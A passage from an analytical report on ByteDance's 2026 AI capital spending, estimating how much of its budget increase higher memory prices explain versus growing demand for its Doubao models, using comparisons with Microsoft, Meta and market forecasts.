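The table compares the price effects at Microsoft and Meta, using their April forecasts. For the total before the price effect, it uses $165 billion for Microsoft ($190 billion minus $25 billion) and $125 billion for Meta (the midpoint of its previous forecast range).

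| | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Price effect | about $25 billion (reported) | $5–10 billion (calculated from the wording) |
| Share of the new total | 13% | 4–7% |
| Share of the total before the price effect | 15% | 4–8% |
| Share of the increase over 2025 spending | 35% | 8–16% |

Microsoft's percentage is about two to four times Meta's, but Microsoft did not necessarily pay more for memory. Meta's figure covers only the change since January. Microsoft's may go back to 2025, before much of the price rise, and would then include increases that Meta had already built into its January range. A company that revised its budget more often would report a smaller price effect each time, even if it paid the same prices.

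The two companies also define capital expenditure differently. Microsoft counts the full value of a finance lease when the lease begins, while Meta counts only the repayments it makes during the year. A large new data centre lease therefore raises Microsoft's total immediately, which makes the effect of higher memory prices a smaller percentage of that total.

Hood said in July that component prices were affecting everybody "equivalently in so many ways". Prices may have risen for every buyer, but TrendForce's account of long-term agreements suggests that the size of the increase depended on each buyer's contracts.

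Executives also have a motive to blame component prices, because investors often dislike higher spending, and a budget increase looks less like a gamble on AI when higher prices explain it. Gerut reported that Meta's shares fell by more than 6% in after-hours trading on the day of its April announcement. Alphabet's fell by about 7% after its July increase. Microsoft's rose by 15.5% the day after it left its investment plans unchanged, though it had also reported fast growth in its cloud business.

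However, blaming prices has a drawback for companies, because they are telling investors that part of the money will buy no extra capacity. Hood told analysts that she had mentioned prices partly to give them "a sense on volumes", so that they would not assume the whole $190 billion was for additional equipment. An executive trying to impress investors with the company's growth would have had reason to leave that out. The timing also supports both companies' explanations, which came just after contract prices for conventional DRAM had almost doubled in a quarter.

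Higher prices did not force either company to raise its budget. Hood said in July that Microsoft could slow its purchases of CPUs and GPUs if demand weakened, and it could have responded to higher component prices in the same way, by buying fewer servers for the same money. It chose to spend more because customers wanted more computing power than it could supply. The $25 billion is what higher prices added to the cost of the equipment Microsoft still wanted to buy, so even this part of the budget depended on its confidence in demand for AI.

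## The other reason given: ByteDance's growing use of AI

ByteDance's AI models processed more than 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, over ten times as many as a year earlier. A token is a small unit of data, such as part of a word, that a model reads or produces. With usage growing that fast, ByteDance would have needed more servers even if memory had stayed cheap. Like Microsoft, it chose to raise its budget rather than buy fewer servers.

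The evidence for this demand is better than that for ByteDance's memory costs, because some of it comes from a named executive. But it is less useful for explaining why the budget changed between December and May.

### Doubao's users and tokens

Doubao is both ByteDance's chatbot and the family of models behind it. Other companies can use the models through ByteDance's cloud service, Volcano Engine. User numbers refer to the chatbot and token counts to the models.

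The chatbot had about 157 million monthly users in August 2025, according to Sacra's *Doubao Fuels ByteDance AI Buildout*. By December it had 227 million, and its daily users had peaked at more than 100 million. These last two figures come from a machine-written digest that accompanies Caixin's *How ByteDance Pulled Ahead in China’s AI Race* (2026) and gets some other dates wrong. On these figures, monthly users grew by about 45% in the four months before the December plan became public. 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026) relays a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost that more than 200 million people used the app each day in the first half of 2026.

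Tan Dai, Volcano Engine's president, announced the 180 trillion figure on 23 June. *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro* (李, 2026) compared it with 120 billion in May 2024. The same newspaper had reported on 2 April that daily use had passed 120 trillion. According to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026), Tan also said usage had grown more than tenfold in a year, so it must have been below 18 trillion in June 2025.

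The table estimates daily usage when the two budgets became public by assuming steady percentage growth between the nearest known dates.

| Date | Tokens per day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 120 billion | Reported |
| June 2025 | under 18 trillion | Calculated |
| 23 December 2025 (December plan) | about 60 trillion | Calculated |
| 2 April 2026 | more than 120 trillion | Reported |
| 9 May 2026 (May budget) | about 145 trillion | Calculated |
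| 23 June 2026 | more than 180 trillion | Reported |

On these estimates, usage grew by a factor of about 2.4 between the December plan and the May budget. But ByteDance would not have needed 2.4 times as many servers, because small models need far less computing per token than large ones, and better software lets the same chips handle more.

Tan, speaking at a Volcano Engine event where he had good reason to stress growth, said there was no sign of a slowdown. But the figures that have dates imply that monthly growth slowed from about 23% before April to about 16% afterwards.

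National statistics don't help much in checking his numbers. China as a whole used 140 trillion tokens a day by March, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026), and more than 500 trillion by June, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). If these figures were comparable, ByteDance's share would have fallen from about 86% to at most 36% in three months. More likely, the two national figures count different things, or ByteDance's do.

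### Video, agents and business customers

ByteDance launched Seedance 2.0, a video-generation model, in February 2026. According to Caixin's digest, it raised demand in China for AI-generated short dramas. ByteDance had opened a public test to business customers by 2 April, but it halted the worldwide release in March after users made videos with recognisable copyrighted characters. Most of the extra demand for video before the May budget therefore probably came from China.

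AI agents also became more popular early in the year. The open-source agent OpenClaw had become popular by March, and ByteDance's workplace app Feishu was the only Chinese messaging platform it supported. Caixin reports that this brought Feishu a surge of users. An agent calls the model repeatedly as it plans, uses software and checks its work, while a chatbot may answer a question just once. In Tan's June demonstration, more than 500 agents made over a thousand rounds of calls to software tools to build a virtual city.

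Business customers were also using more tokens. By June, more than 200 companies were each using over a trillion tokens a year on Volcano Engine, up from 100 at the end of 2025, according to 证券时报. The newspaper also reports that Volcano Engine handled 49.5% of the 1,944 trillion tokens that customers used on Chinese public clouds in 2025. That is about 2.6 trillion a day, far below the total for Doubao's models even in the middle of that year. ByteDance's own products therefore probably used most of the Doubao models' tokens, unless the cloud survey missed much of its customers' use.

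ByteDance's best-known AI product, the Doubao app, directly brought in less than 1 million yuan a day in the first half of 2026, mostly from shopping commissions, according to LatePost. At that rate, it would earn less than 365 million yuan a year, or under 0.2% of the May budget. ByteDance's AI models may also increase its sales of advertising and cloud services.

ByteDance's leaders have described AI as a long-term commitment. In September, chief executive Liang Rubo said the company would put more resources into business customers as agents became practical, according to Yicai Global's *China’s ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature*. Co-founder Zhang Yiming recently told AI staff that ByteDance could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic at the frontier, but not before 2029 or 2030, according to people cited in 金融界's *字节跳动据报数周内推AI智能体* (2026). A company planning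 that far ahead would be unlikely to stop buying servers because memory was expensive for one year. But both statements came after the May budget, so they are only indirect evidence of what its planners thought in spring.

### What changed between December and May

Demand, like memory prices, can explain the budget increase only if it grew faster than ByteDance's planners had expected. Usage had already grown by up to 150 times between May 2024 and June 2025, from a very low base, so the planners could easily have assumed that it would more than double again by May.

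Some of the demand was harder to predict. Seedance 2.0 and the enthusiasm for OpenClaw both came after the December plan became public. ByteDance also paid 1 billion yuan to be the exclusive AI cloud partner for the 16 February Spring Festival Gala, a hugely popular television show. Its managers would have known about their own launches in advance, but not how many people would use them.

The timing therefore fits the claim that ByteDance raised the budget because of its growing commitment to AI. It fits the explanation based on memory prices equally well, since DRAM prices rose steeply over the same months.

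A "growing commitment to AI" could also mean spending on things other than servers. Caixin's digest says the 160 billion yuan for 2026 included 20 billion for improving language models and applications and 5 billion for recruiting specialists and funding research. If so, that part of the budget would hardly depend on memory prices. But the *Financial Times*'s sources described the whole 160 billion as capital expenditure, which normally excludes most wages, so the digest may have mixed in other spending.

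### Data centres in Thailand and Finland

Alongside the May budget, The Decoder listed a $25 billion project in Thailand and an additional $1.2 billion data centre in Finland. It gave no schedule for either and did not say whether the 2026 total included any of that money.

Most of the Thai project almost certainly falls outside the 2026 budget. Together the two projects cost $26.2 billion, or about 87% of the $30 billion May budget. If ByteDance paid for both in 2026, it would have only about $4 billion left for everything in China, though Feng reported that it was giving a larger part of that year's budget to Chinese chips. Spread evenly over five years, the Thai project would cost $5 billion a year, about a sixth of the budget. The Finnish project would take 4% even if ByteDance paid for it all at once. If ByteDance leases the Thai site, as it often does abroad, much of the cost would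 not count as capex.

The project may also have become less useful. The US restrictions pushing ByteDance towards Chinese chips for 2027 limit remote access to advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). The restrictions came in November, too late to influence the May budget, but they make ByteDance's spending abroad harder to predict.

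### The report of $70 billion

On 27 May, eighteen days after Feng's article, Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was discussing capital expenditure of as much as $70 billion for 2026, more than double the 2025 figure. At the May exchange rate, that is roughly 470 billion yuan, well over twice the May budget. Bloomberg's sources described the figure as an upper limit still under discussion, so ByteDance may not have replaced that budget.

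The two reports may also cover different spending. Zhang and Xing gave 150 billion yuan, or about $22 billion, for AI infrastructure in 2025, and $70 billion would be more than three times that. A reporter who writes "more than double" is probably starting from a larger figure, between $23 billion and $35 billion. That figure could include equipment for ByteDance's other businesses, in which case a wider definition would explain part of the gap between $30 billion and $70 billion.

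Later reports repeated the figure without confirming it:

| Date in 2026 | Status of the $70 billion | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 27 May | Under discussion, as a maximum | Bloomberg |
| 19 August | Under consideration; $100 billion discussed for 2027 | 鞭牛士, relaying Bloomberg |
| 4 September | Under consideration, as a maximum | TechNode, relaying Yicai |
| 12 November | A plan at the core of ByteDance's AI strategy, with no year given | 金融界 |

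鞭牛士's *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026) added that the $100 billion for 2027 depended on good economic and business conditions, and that a ByteDance spokesperson did not comment. 金融界's November article used the word "plan", which sounds firmer than "considering", but the change may just be the writer's, since the article is a short summary of what unnamed people said. With less than two months of the year left, people were still describing a maximum rather than what ByteDance had spent.

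*China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Rhodium Group that 13 listed Chinese companies will spend 932 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2026, 103% more than in 2025. The forecast excludes ByteDance, which is not listed. ByteDance's May budget was about a third higher than its 2025 spending, a much smaller increase than the one forecast for the listed companies, so a much larger final total would not be surprising.

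Forecasts for 2027 differ. Rhodium expects the 13 companies to spend more than 1.2 trillion yuan, but three people told Reuters in December that they expected Chinese cloud providers' AI investment to slow, now that US rules had made Nvidia's computing power harder to obtain.

### Profits and borrowing

ByteDance's 2025 profit of about $50 billion would cover the May budget of $30 billion in capital expenditure, although the company also needs cash for other purposes. A $70 billion budget would exceed that profit by about $20 billion. Bloomberg's sources said in May that profit would pay for much of the larger amount.

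In June ByteDance began talking to banks about a loan of around $20 billion. Banks offered more, and by early September it had lined up $29.6 billion, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026). The banks were still confirming their shares, and nobody had signed the agreement. It would be ByteDance's largest foreign loan, above the $10.8 billion it raised in 2024. *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (丁, 2026) reports an interest rate 0.68 percentage points above a standard benchmark, compared with 0.85 on ByteDance's earlier foreign borrowing. ByteDance had also sold its games business Moonton for $6 billion.

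The original loan target equals the $20 billion gap between the 2025 profit and a $70 billion budget, but this may be a coincidence. The loan's stated purpose is general corporate use, and part of the 2024 loan refinanced older debt. Borrowing this much makes higher spending more plausible, but it doesn't show that ByteDance approved the $70 billion budget.

ByteDance's net profit fell by a single-digit percentage to $20 billion in the first half of 2026, while revenue rose about 30%, according to The Information. TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026), citing the same report, gave revenue as $120 billion. The net profit margin was therefore about 16.7%, down from 26% in 2023 and 21% in 2024, according to 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026), which linked the fall mainly to AI investment.

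The Information's growth rates imply that ByteDance's profit in the first half of 2025 was $20–22 billion, or 22–24% of revenue. At those margins, it would have made $26–29 billion in the first half of 2026, so its costs were roughly $6–9 billion higher than if they had grown in line with revenue. Comparing the $20 billion with half of 2025's $50 billion would be misleading. Bloomberg's *TikTok Owner ByteDance on Track for $50 Billion Profit in 2025* (2025) put profit for the first three quarters of that year at about $40 billion, so ByteDance would have had to earn nearly as much in the third quarter as in the first two combined. That would be an unusual jump, and the two outlets' sources may have counted profit differently.

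The extra $6–9 billion is not capital expenditure either. A company spreads the cost of a server over the server's expected life, so most of what ByteDance spent on servers in 2026 will reduce profits in later years, while running costs reduce profit immediately. Some of the extra cost may also be unrelated to AI.

Higher memory prices and larger purchases also affect profit in the same way. If ByteDance bought 1,000 servers at 500,000 yuan each and used them for five years, they would cost 100 million yuan a year. If higher memory prices raised the price of each server to 600,000 yuan, the annual cost would be 120 million yuan, the same as if ByteDance had bought 1,200 servers at the old price. To tell the two apart, an outsider would need to know how many servers ByteDance bought or what it paid for each, and the company has published neither.

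## How much of the increase memory prices can explain

Higher memory prices can explain about two-thirds of ByteDance's 40 billion yuan budget increase, if memory makes up 30% of the May budget and costs 1.8 times what the planners assumed in December. Leaving out HBM, whose contract prices did not rise, lowers the share to just under half. Other assumptions give shares from 15% to slightly more than 100%.

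All these percentages are calculated from two main inputs, neither of which comes from ByteDance. The 30% is an estimate for large cloud providers, and the price ratio of 1.8 comes from market surveys. No analyst appears to have published an estimate for ByteDance itself.

### The formulas

The price ratio is the memory price a company actually faces divided by the price it assumed when it first drew up its budget. Dividing the new memory bill by this ratio gives what the same memory would have cost at the assumed price. The difference between the two amounts is the price effect:

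Price effect = memory bill in the new budget × (1 − 1 ÷ price ratio)

Volume effect = total increase − price effect

Suppose a company plans to buy 100 memory modules at 1,000 yuan each, for 100,000 yuan, but ends up buying 120 at 1,800 yuan each, for 216,000 yuan. The price ratio is 1.8. At the planned price, the 120 modules would have cost 120,000 yuan, so the price effect is 96,000 yuan of the 116,000 yuan increase. The other 20,000 yuan is the volume effect, the cost of the 20 extra modules at the planned price.

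Only the part of a price rise that the plan did not allow for counts toward the price effect. If the company had expected to pay 1,800 yuan from the start, the ratio would be 1 and the price effect zero, even if modules had cost 600 yuan the year before. Conventional DRAM prices roughly tripled between ByteDance's two plans, but its planners would have expected some of the rise, so its ratio should be well below 3.

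The volume effect is whatever remains, so it also includes price rises in goods other than memory. With memory at 30% of the May budget, 140 billion yuan is left for everything else. If those goods cost 2% more than planned, about 2.7 billion yuan of the apparent volume effect would come from higher non-memory prices.

### Where the ratio of 1.8 comes from

The ratio depends on what memory prices ByteDance's planners expected in December and in May, and neither expectation is public. This calculation assumes that in December they expected prices to rise 55–60% in the first quarter, as TrendForce forecast on 5 January, and then stay flat. It also assumes that in May they expected prices to stay at second-quarter levels for the rest of the year.

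The table shows both assumptions on the same scale as the price series, where the contract price of conventional DRAM in the fourth quarter of 2025 is 100.

| Quarter | December assumption | May assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1Q26 | 157.5 | 195.5 |
| 2Q26 | 157.5 | 314 |
| 3Q26 | 157.5 | 314 |
| 4Q26 | 157.5 | 314 |
| Average | 157.5 | 284 |

For a company that spread its purchases evenly over the year, the ratio would be 284 ÷ 157.5, or about 1.8. The 195.5 depends on the first-quarter outcome, which TrendForce did not publish until 1 June. Using TrendForce's February forecast of 90–95% instead gives a ratio of 1.78.

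The January forecast came out after the December plan, so it stands in for what a well-informed buyer would have expected at the time.

The ratios for other kinds of memory are similar. In January, TrendForce forecast that server DRAM prices would rise by more than 60%. They actually rose by 93–98% in the first quarter and 53–58% in the second, according to quarterly figures reproduced by Evertiq, which gives a ratio of at most 1.73. For NAND flash, the ratio is 1.82, based on TrendForce's January forecast, the first-quarter outcome and the second-quarter forecast.

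### The central example

If memory takes 30% of a 200 billion yuan budget, the memory bill is 60 billion yuan. At the prices assumed in December, the same memory would have cost about 33 billion (60 ÷ 1.8). Higher prices would therefore explain about 27 billion yuan, or two-thirds, of the 40 billion increase.

The volume effect is the remaining 13 billion, about 8% of the December plan. On these figures, ByteDance planned to buy only about 8% more equipment with a 25% larger budget.

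The example also implies that memory made up a smaller share of the December plan than of the May budget. Without the price effect, the May budget would have been about 173 billion yuan, including 33 billion (19%) for memory. That share is well above the 8% that SemiAnalysis estimated for large cloud providers in 2024, which is to be expected because prices were already rising in late 2025.

The next table shows the price effect for three memory shares and two price ratios. The 30% share comes from SemiAnalysis, and the 47% share from TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026). The 15% share represents a company that spends most of its budget on accelerators or rents many of its ordinary servers. No firm has published a share that low for 2026.

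| Memory's share of the May budget | Price ratio 1.25 | Price ratio 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (30 billion yuan) | 6 billion, 15% of the increase | 13 billion, 33% |
| 30% (60 billion yuan) | 12 billion, 30% | 27 billion, 67% |
| 47% (94 billion yuan) | 19 billion, 47% | 42 billion, 104% |

The lower ratio would apply to a buyer that had fixed its prices for the whole year at the first-quarter level (195.5 ÷ 157.5 = 1.24). In that column, the share of the increase happens to equal memory's share of the budget, because a fifth of 200 billion is 40 billion.

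A result above 100% would mean that the extra money did not cover the higher cost of memory. In the bottom right case, higher prices add 42 billion yuan to the cost of the planned equipment, but the budget rises by only 40 billion. ByteDance would have to buy about 1% less equipment than it planned in December, despite spending 25% more. Its growing commitment to AI, the other reason Feng's source gave, could then not have led to a net increase in equipment, though it could explain why ByteDance did not cut its purchases further.

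That case combines TrendForce's 47%, published in late August after DRAM prices had risen again, with a ratio of 1.8 that reflects expectations in May. A planner who expected second-quarter prices to last would probably have expected memory to take up less than 47% of the year's budget. SemiAnalysis gave its 30% on 3 April, according to Tom's Hardware, so that figure is closer to ByteDance's decision, but it may be a little low because the firm expected a smaller price rise than the one that followed.

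At a ratio of 1.8, higher prices would explain half the increase if memory made up 22.5% of the budget, and all of it if memory made up 45%. At a ratio of 1.25, memory would have to make up half the budget for higher prices to explain half the increase.

Feng's sources gave 200 billion yuan as a minimum for the May total, and the results also fall if the total was well above that. With a total of 220 billion, the price effect in the central example is 29 billion of the 60 billion increase, or 49%. The bottom right case drops from 104% to 77%.

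### Other assumptions about prices

The assumption that planners expected flat prices after the first quarter is probably the weaker of the two. In early 2026 TrendForce expected prices to keep rising for three more quarters, according to I-Connect007's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak*. A cautious planner might have expected the same in December. But planners who worked from an early draft might not have allowed for any rise.

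The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps memory at 30% of a 200 billion yuan budget.

| Assumption | Price ratio | Price effect, billion yuan | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central example | 1.8 | 27 | 67% |
| December plan allowed for 10% more in each quarter after the first | 1.56 | 21 | 54% |
| December plan allowed for 25% more in each quarter after the first | 1.25 | 12 | 30% |
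| December plan used 4Q25 prices for the whole year | 2.84 | 39 | 97% |
| In May, planners expected prices to return to the 1Q26 level by July | 1.43 | 18 | 45% |
| In May, planners expected the later rises that TrendForce went on to report or forecast | 2.03 | 30 | 76% |

ByteDance's December assumptions therefore affect the result more than its May expectations do. The result ranges from 45% to 76% depending on what ByteDance expected in May for the second half of 2026, and from 30% to 97% depending on what it assumed in December.

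In May, a buyer could reasonably have expected prices to keep rising, and in July TrendForce (2026) was still forecasting a rise of 13–18% for the third quarter. A buyer that expected no change was too optimistic, but planners could have made much larger errors in December.

TrendForce's forecasts for the whole DRAM market give another estimate of the ratio. In early 2026 the firm expected DRAM revenue of $404.3 billion for the year. On 29 May TrendForce (2026) raised the forecast to $618.7 billion, 1.53 times as much. Chipmakers could hardly increase output within a few months, so most of the revision must reflect higher prices.

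However, the two forecasts start from different estimates of 2025 revenue. Growth of 303% instead of 144% implies a ratio of 1.65. At these two ratios, memory prices explain 52% and 59% of ByteDance's increase.

Both are lower than 1.8, partly because the first forecast already included price rises throughout the year, and partly because DRAM revenue includes HBM, whose contract prices were largely settled before the surge. A planner who relied on TrendForce's early outlook for the whole year would have been less surprised than one who expected prices to level off after March.

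### Comparison with Microsoft, Meta and RBC's estimate

Applying Microsoft's estimate to ByteDance also gives about two-thirds of the increase. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its $190 billion budget, or 13%, to higher component prices. The same proportion of ByteDance's 200 billion yuan budget is about 26 billion yuan, or 66% of its increase.

This result matches the central example partly by luck, because Microsoft's baseline is unknown and its figure covers all components. Tom's Hardware attributed the whole $25 billion to higher memory prices, but if memory accounted for only 80% of it, the result for ByteDance would fall to 53%.

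An estimate based on Meta's plan is much lower. Component prices added roughly 4–8% to that plan, and the same percentages of ByteDance's December plan would be 6.4–12.8 billion yuan, or 16–32% of the increase.

Those figures probably understate the effect for ByteDance, which made its plan in December. Meta would have known many of its first-quarter contract prices by the time it set its earlier range in late January, but ByteDance's planners had to guess at theirs.

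A rough correction assumes that Meta based its January range on first-quarter prices, at 195.5 on the index, lasting all year. Moving to the May average of 284 multiplies prices by 1.45, making the price effect 31% of the memory bill. Starting instead from the December assumption of 157.5 raises the effect to 44%, or about 1.4 times as much. On that basis, Meta's experience would imply 23–45% for ByteDance. This corrects only for the baseline date, and Meta may also buy different equipment on different terms.

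The closest published calculation to this one is by the investment bank RBC Capital Markets and covers Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. According to *Big Tech capex growth may be far slower than it looks*, RBC's analysts expected the four companies' spending on data centre memory to rise from about $107 billion in 2025 to $237 billion in 2026. They attributed about $98 billion of the $130 billion rise to higher prices alone.

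RBC's $98 billion is about 16% of the nearly $600 billion that the four companies were then expected to spend in 2026. The same share of ByteDance's May budget would be 33 billion yuan, or 82% of the increase. But RBC compared 2026 with 2025, so its figure includes price rises that ByteDance may already have budgeted for in December.

If RBC's analysts used the same formula, their price effect of $98 billion in a bill of $237 billion implies a price ratio of 1.7, slightly below 1.8 even though RBC started from the lower prices of 2025. RBC's figures include HBM, and its analysts may have expected a smaller rise in other memory prices than the one that followed. The lower ratio suggests that 1.8 may be too high for ByteDance's whole memory bill, even if it is about right for the DRAM and flash the company buys separately.

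China's trade figures show a similar pattern. The country imported $362 billion of integrated circuits in the first seven months of 2026, 58% more than a year earlier, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies. BOFIT found that much of the growth in China's trade reflected higher prices, with import volumes rising far more slowly than values. Chinese buyers were evidently not protected from higher prices, but the chip import figures cannot isolate memory because they also include processors and many other chips.

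### If ByteDance spends $70 billion

Memory prices would explain much less of the increase if ByteDance spent $70 billion, the highest figure Bloomberg reported was under discussion. At 6.8 yuan to the dollar, that is about 476 billion yuan, or 316 billion more than the December plan.

| | 30% memory share | 47% memory share |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bill | 143 billion yuan | 224 billion yuan |
| Price effect at a ratio of 1.8 | 63 billion yuan | 99 billion yuan |
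| Share of the increase | 20% | 31% |
| Volume effect | 253 billion yuan | 217 billion yuan |
| Volume effect as a share of the December plan | 158% | 135% |

The price effect is more than twice as large in yuan as with the May budget, because ByteDance would be paying the higher price on far more memory, but the total increase is almost eight times as large. ByteDance would be buying well over twice as much equipment as it had planned in December, and higher memory prices could not be the main reason for the budget increase.

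Even if memory made up 30% of the $70 billion budget and all of it cost three times what the planners had assumed, higher prices would account for 95 billion yuan, or 30% of the increase. The comparison also assumes that the $70 billion covers the same kinds of spending as the December plan, which is uncertain.

### High-bandwidth memory

The central example applies the ratio of 1.8 to all of ByteDance's memory, including the HBM inside its accelerators. This is its most serious fault, because HBM contract prices fell in 2026. TrendForce attributes part of SK hynix's slower price growth in the first quarter to falling HBM prices, since HBM made up a larger share of its shipments than of its rivals'. SK hynix's DRAM revenue rose 62.5% from the previous quarter, while Samsung's rose 93.4%.

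No public figure exists for the HBM in ByteDance's budget, but the price of one Nvidia product allows a rough estimate. Memory makes up about 21% of what a buyer pays for the Vera Rubin Superchip. If the same share applied to the 85 billion yuan that ByteDance planned to spend on AI processors, memory would account for about 18 billion yuan.

Buyers had negotiated many of the 2026 HBM contracts before the December plan, so planners could have known roughly what accelerators would cost. If HBM prices matched the plan, the price effect applies only to the other 42 billion yuan of memory and falls from 27 billion yuan to about 19 billion, or 47% of the increase.

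The estimate of 18 billion yuan could be too high, because the Superchip's memory includes some low-power DRAM and many Chinese accelerators carry less HBM than Nvidia's. It could be too low if ByteDance has raised its processor budget since December. Some Chinese chip designers buy foreign HBM through indirect channels, where prices may have changed after the plan. If ByteDance paid 25% more than planned for all its HBM, that would add 3.6 billion yuan and raise the result to 56%.

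Nvidia may also have raised its chip prices. In April SemiAnalysis expected the price of Nvidia's B200 accelerator to rise by up to 20% by the end of the year, largely because of memory costs. But ByteDance uses such chips mainly in data centres it leases abroad, and this budget excludes the rent.

Separating HBM also allows a check of the results against the December plan, which left about 75 billion yuan for everything except AI processors. For DRAM and SSDs to explain the whole 40 billion increase at a ratio of 1.8, ByteDance would have had to plan on buying 50 billion yuan of them, leaving only 25 billion for CPUs, networking equipment, buildings and everything else. That is hard to believe unless nearly all of the 75 billion was for ordinary servers with large amounts of memory.

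The 47% result requires much less spending on DRAM and SSDs. If ByteDance increased all its purchases in proportion, the December plan would have contained about 21 billion yuan of them, or 27% of the 75 billion. That share is plausible for a company that rents most of its buildings and also buys general-purpose servers.

### Contracts signed earlier

A company that fixed its memory prices before they rose would have a lower ratio than the market. If ByteDance had bought half its memory at the prices in the December plan and half at 1.8 times those prices, its average ratio would be 1.4, and the price effect in the central example would fall to 17 billion yuan, or 43% of the increase. Memory that ByteDance had stockpiled before prices rose would have a similar effect.

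If HBM is also excluded, the price effect is 12 billion yuan, or 30% of the increase. The central example gives the same result with a ratio of 1.25, so a well-protected buyer could have faced a modest increase even while market prices rose sharply.

ByteDance's known contracts give little reason to assume that much protection. Its deal with the memory maker CXMT became public around CXMT's stock market debut on 27 July, more than two months after the May budget, according to TechNews' *長鑫存儲獲字節跳動逾 70 億美元五年期大單，為掛牌上市後營運添柴火* (2026). Wang reported that ByteDance's talks with Samsung and SK hynix were still going on in October.

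ByteDance could still have had an unreported annual agreement. If it signed one in January at the 60–70% increase that memory makers were then asking for, it would have paid slightly more than the central example assumes for the December plan, but would have avoided most of the rise that followed.

### Buying less memory

The main formula calculates the value of the memory in ByteDance's May plan, so it leaves out memory the company had decided not to buy. If ByteDance put less memory in each system, its memory bill would understate how much higher prices had disrupted the December plan.

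A second formula starts from the quantities in the old plan instead:

Price effect = memory bill in the old budget × (price ratio − 1)

In the module example, the company planned to buy 100 modules and the price rose by 800 yuan, so this formula gives 80,000 yuan instead of 96,000. The 16,000 yuan difference is the extra 800 yuan on each of the 20 additional modules. Both price and volume caused that part of the increase, and there is no single correct way to divide it between them. The main formula includes it in the price effect.

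The difference is small for ByteDance if it increased all its purchases in proportion. The December plan would then have included about 31 billion yuan of memory. The second formula gives a price effect of about 25 billion yuan, or 62% of the increase, compared with 67% from the main formula.

The results differ more if ByteDance cut back on memory. Suppose the December plan included 40 billion yuan of memory and ByteDance later reduced the quantity by a sixth. Its memory bill in May would still be 60 billion yuan, so the main formula would still give 67% of the increase. But the second formula would give 32 billion yuan, or 80%, because it measures what the original quantity would have cost. The main formula's result would then be 13 percentage points lower than the second's, instead of about 5 points higher.

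The same 30% share should not be used for both budgets. The December plan would then contain 48 billion yuan of memory, and the second formula would give a price effect of 38 billion, or 96% of the increase. But the May memory bill of 60 billion yuan would buy only 33 billion yuan of memory at December prices, so ByteDance would have to cut its planned quantity by about 31%, which would be odd when its AI usage was growing so quickly.

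Rising prices can also lead companies to buy more memory temporarily. In late May, TrendForce expected prices to keep rising through 2027, and a buyer that agreed might have bought some of the next year's memory early. If ByteDance added 5 billion yuan of such purchases, measured at December prices, both formulas would count them as volume, even though expected price increases had caused them.
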